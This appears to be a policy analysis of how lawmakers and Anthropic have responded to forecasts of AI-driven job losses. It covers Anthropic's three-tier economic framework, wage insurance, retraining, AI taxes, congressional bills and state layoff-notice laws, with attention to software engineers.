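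Neither projection tests Amodei's view, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warned in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods were "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress became much faster. Its count of developers for 2026, the first full year in which coding agents were in wide use, should come out in summer 2027.

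## What lawmakers were asked to do, and what they did

Amodei has been asking governments since May 2025 to prepare for job losses before they show up in official figures. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted many bills on AI and jobs but passed none. A few states had told employers to disclose when AI caused a mass layoff.

### What Amodei had asked for by February 2026

In May 2025, Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and told Axios that most lawmakers were unaware of what was coming. He mainly wanted them to take the possibility seriously. His most concrete suggestion was a token tax of about 3% of AI companies' revenue.

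In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) offered a longer list of nine ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, grouped by how badly AI might hurt workers. One idea for almost any scenario was to pay $10,000 a year to employers who create formal trainee jobs. If many people lost work, governments might tax computing power or tokens, or copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose jobs to foreign competition. The ideas for the worst case included a value-added tax and public funds that would own stakes in AI companies.

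Anthropic said the list did not necessarily represent its positions, so lawmakers could not treat most of it as a request. The clear exception was faster permits for data centres and power lines, which Anthropic had long sought and which would help its business.

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December, Amodei said government would have to step in. His January essay was a little more specific. He wanted better and faster data on job losses, and progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, though he did not propose a rate. He told billionaires they should support a well-designed tax because they would otherwise get a badly designed one. He also urged employers to find new work for their staff, and wealthy people to give more away.

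Those were the requests to lawmakers in February 2026, when the claims about Claude's code were spreading. Anthropic did not propose wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits until June.

### The three tiers

Alongside Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic (2026) released an Economic Policy Framework, this time as its own position. Some of the measures would apply whatever happens to jobs. Anthropic wants better official statistics, including compulsory reporting by AI companies, and a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector. It also wants states to replace the computer systems behind unemployment insurance, many of which could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. The other measures depend mainly on how high unemployment rises.

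| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for workers in hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

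The investment accounts would extend a federal scheme that opens accounts for children at birth. Anthropic proposes letting the accounts hold shares in AI companies and letting people withdraw money to retrain or move. It concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7% a year would hold about $1,225 after three years and $3,870 after twenty, so it would do little for an engineer who loses her job in 2029.

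In the second tier, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to slow how quickly firms replace workers. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Companies that sell coding agents, including Anthropic, could lose sales under such a rule, but only after unemployment had roughly doubled.

Anthropic is not ready to recommend specific policies for the third tier, and it does not define "historical peaks". US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. If that is the peak, even unemployment at the top of Amodei's forecast range of 10% to 20% would fall in the second tier.

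Anthropic also expects to phase out some of its tools for the first two tiers if the country approaches the third. Wage insurance and retention credits, for example, reward people for having jobs or employers for providing them, which makes less sense if there are permanently too few jobs.

### Evidence for wage insurance, retraining and retention credits

Wage insurance makes temporary payments to displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Suppose a developer earning $136,000, about the median, loses her job and takes another at $96,000. A scheme that replaced half the difference would pay her $20,000 a year, but a $10,000 cap would halve that. Anthropic wants both a cap and a time limit but gives no figure for either. A low cap would matter more to engineers than to most workers because their pay can drop by a larger amount.

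The payments are meant to get people back to work sooner by making a lower-paid job more attractive. Anthropic cites a 2024 study by Hyman and colleagues as evidence that this works in the United States, and that wage insurance there can pay for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. It acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American result is promising for an engineer who can find other office work, but less relevant if AI reduces demand for many kinds of office work at once, as Amodei expects, because wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

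The evidence on retraining is mixed too. Traditional government programmes have had uneven results, while shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Anthropic therefore wants grants for the shorter courses, which place people in jobs that are in strong demand now. Such placements could become harder if AI changes which jobs are in demand faster than people can train for them.

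Retention credits would cut a company's taxes for several years if it adopted AI and moved workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic reads the research as showing that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms. It also warns of fraud, citing a pandemic relief programme. A fast-growing software company could also collect the credit for engineers it would have kept anyway.

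Amodei thinks governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of these measures, because productivity gains from AI are likely to offset them. This argument is reasonable where AI has actually replaced workers, since the employer then has the gains, but weaker where companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do, as many executives say they have.

### Taxes, basic income and the $200 million pledge

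Anthropic was more cautious about taxing AI in its second document than in its first. In October 2025 it listed taxes on tokens and computing power among its ideas for responding to moderate job losses. In June 2026 it moved them to the third tier, as candidates for further study, along with higher capital gains taxes and taxes on consumption. Lawmakers who followed the second document would wait much longer before taxing Anthropic, though neither document committed the company to a particular tax.

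The company says new taxes are needed because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. If AI shifts income from workers to capital owners, the government collects a smaller share of a growing economy just as more people need support.

The best thing to tax may also change. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic summarised in October, think a tax on tokens sold to people could work while people consume the most. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better, though it would discourage investment.

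Amodei wrote in June that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. At present, a tax on AI companies would raise too little for this. His 3% token tax would have raised $420 million a year from Anthropic in February 2026, enough to pay 35,000 people $1,000 a month. The tax would cover other companies too, and revenue may grow enormously, but a basic income funded this way would have to wait for the growth that Amodei predicts.

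Before turning to a basic income, Anthropic would extend unemployment benefits and gradually move recipients toward equal payments. It thinks benefits based on a person's old salary become hard to justify when people are out of work for years. As payments became more equal, a former software engineer would lose more than a former receptionist.

On the page that launched Amodei's essay and the framework, Anthropic also committed $200 million to a research fund and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers. The fund will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies, not for support to people who have lost their jobs. Because the evidence on wage insurance and retraining is mixed, trials could be very useful if they finish before lawmakers have to choose.

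### What the tiers would do for software engineers

Anthropic's tiers are based on the unemployment rate, which would rise only slightly even if software jobs collapsed. If half of the country's 1,717,800 developers, about 859,000 people, lost their jobs at once, unemployment in a labour force of about 170 million would rise from 5% to 5.5%.

| What happens, starting from 5% unemployment | People out of work | Rise in unemployment |
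|---|---|---|
| Half of developers lose their jobs | 0.86 million | 0.5 points |
| All developers lose their jobs | 1.7 million | 1.0 point |
| Half of all workers in programming-heavy jobs lose them | 3.0 million | 1.8 points |
| Unemployment reaches 10% | 8.5 million | 5.0 points |

The third row uses Crane and Soto's broad definition of coders, which covers about 3.7% of US workers. The first three rows assume that nobody finds another job or stops looking, so the real effect would be smaller. If companies cut half of developers' jobs over four years and each developer who lost a job took six months to find another, about 107,000 would be unemployed at any one time. That would add 0.06 percentage points to the unemployment rate, too little to notice in the monthly figures.

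Amodei could therefore be right about half of all software engineers while the country stayed in the first tier. The engineers would have access to wage insurance, training grants and help finding a job. They would not have the second-tier aid that Anthropic designed for workers in "industries facing acute AI-driven displacement", which could include longer income support, subsidised retraining and relocation money.

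Young people looking for their first software job would get even less, though the evidence of harm so far is strongest for them. They have no previous salary for wage insurance to replace, and many have not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefits. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new entrants who look for work but can't find it, but also puts these in the second tier.

Anthropic also asks governments to watch other signals, such as wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force. National averages of these would also miss a slump in one occupation. The proposed government unit would be more useful, because it would track AI sector by sector and recommend when to respond. If its warnings could release aid to a single industry, that would solve most of the problem. Anthropic similarly says that the triggers for the existing federal programme for extending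 unemployment benefits "can fire late and unevenly".

Aid modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance would avoid the problem, since workers could qualify based on what happened at their own employer. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed such a programme for automation, starting at about $700 million a year, and Anthropic included it in its October list. If 215,000 developers lost their jobs each year and nobody else applied, the starting budget would provide about $3,260 each. The programme would have to grow quickly, which its designers intended to make possible.

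### Bills in Congress

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Hawley said experts projected that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Amodei had given Axios the same forecast, so his warning had probably reached at least one senator.

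The bill would make listed companies, federal agencies and some private companies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Unfilled positions matter most for software, where companies have hired fewer young people without dismissing many. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026.

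GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to 15 March 2026, so Congress was already working on the issue when Amodei wrote his January essay. Most of the early bills would collect data or support training, while later ones would spend more.

| Proposal | Date | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | More federal data on AI and jobs, and disclosure when AI contributes to a mass layoff |
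| AI Workforce Training Act | By March 2026 | Tax credit for 30% of employers' spending on AI training, up to $2,500 a worker each year |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | By March 2026 | Commission on AI and the economy, with a first report within seven months |
| Workforce Transparency Act | 2026 | Voluntary sharing of data on how people use AI at work |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | June 2026 | Rules for AI companies, with better labour data and disclosure of AI's part in mass layoffs |
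| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Training and a stronger safety net, funded by a tax on large technology companies |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Longer and broader unemployment benefits, and income for displaced workers who retrain |

The PREPARE Act comes closest to Anthropic's request for better statistics. It would set up a research hub on AI and work, test which tasks AI can automate and forecast employment in the most exposed occupations. It would authorise $53.5 million over five years, about a quarter of what Anthropic pledged to its research fund. Warner's Workforce Transparency Act is weaker than what Anthropic asked for, because AI companies could decline to share their data.

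The Great American AI Act had bipartisan sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and covered far more than jobs. Much of the debate concerned its plan to override state AI laws, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Industry, civil society and labour groups soon opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A popular measure on layoff data can easily stall in a bill this broad and contested.

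Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act comes closest to the tax on AI companies that Amodei had suggested. Its tax would pay for an "AI Horizon Fund". The president of the Teamsters union is among the supporters whose statements appear in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026).

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would allow 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Most states now pay for up to 26 weeks. The extended benefits would start earlier than Anthropic's second tier, but if unemployment began at 5%, about 6 million more people would have to be out of work first. The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would also require states to offer at least 26 weeks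 by January 2028.

Other parts of Wyden's proposal would suit software better. A "Transition Wages" programme would support people displaced by AI while they retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance would help people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The committee mentioned no unemployment threshold for either. Wyden also proposed a tax on data centres to help pay for worker support. All four sponsors of his bill are Democrats, who were in the minority in the Senate, so it had little chance of passing in 2026.

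None of these proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### State rules on layoff notices

States moved faster, mostly by adding AI to laws that already required employers to give notice of mass layoffs. California went furthest with Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027. If AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer will have to say in its 60-day notice which job functions it is automating. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

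CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows successive versions of the bill, the first of which was much stronger. It would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was smaller. At employers with more than 100 staff, displaced workers would have had the first chance to bid for other jobs. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI.

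Legislators removed all of these provisions. Instead, the state's employment department has to report on AI's effects on hiring by January 2028. The last of the removed provisions would have been the most useful for checking Amodei's forecast, because a company that stops hiring graduates may never announce a layoff.

New York has had the longest experience, but only Nespresso had ticked the AI box on the state's layoff form by late May 2026. Nationwide, by contrast, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 for which employers cited AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

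New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026 to get better information on how AI affects jobs. Each year, listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. In late August the bill's sponsors and several unions were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella did not include it among the state rules she described in December.

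A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI or other technological change. It may have the same problem as New York's form, because employers still have to judge the cause themselves.

### Objections from economists, employers and unions

Some economists doubt that lawmakers have much to respond to yet. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the PREPARE Act in July 2026, most of the expert witnesses played down the risk of mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the figures for young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out. She still wanted better data, including wage records that show each worker's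 occupation.

This is a good reason not to start an expensive programme for the unemployed, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Two other witnesses at the hearing worried about risks that national unemployment figures would not reveal. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, thought the greatest long-term risk was that people would lose the career paths through which they gain experience. Justin Heck, of the non-profit Opportunity@Work, warned that companies could dismantle the pipeline that produces their future managers.

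Another objection is that nobody can reliably tell which job losses AI has caused. GovAI raises this doubt about the reporting bills, and employers themselves may not know. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, proposes a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". An engineer laid off by Block would not have to prove that AI was responsible. This would cost more because more people would qualify, but it is the most practical approach for software, where high interest rates, overhiring and AI have all contributed to layoffs.

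Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. Benefits support people while they look for work, and even a full year may not be enough if their old occupation is shrinking permanently. Anthropic agrees, so it proposes long-term income support for its third tier.

Business groups object mainly to the cost of reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final law addresses much of that complaint, since it adds information to notices that employers already have to send. It doesn't change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the notice period or the penalties, as the law firm Littler points out in *California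 Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The objection is stronger against New York's bill, which would require a company with 51 employees to calculate each year how many hours AI had saved.

Unions supported these reporting laws but wanted lawmakers to move faster and do more. In a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, worker advocates complained that nearly two years after a bipartisan Senate group set out a plan for AI policy, the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive legislation. They could make a similar complaint about Anthropic's first tier, which would pay employers to keep staff and would help workers who have lost their jobs. Unlike the first version of SB 951, it would not give anyone a right to longer notice or to another job at the same company. Employers could reply that such rights would make them more reluctant to hire, a serious concern in software because beginners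 already struggle to find a first job.
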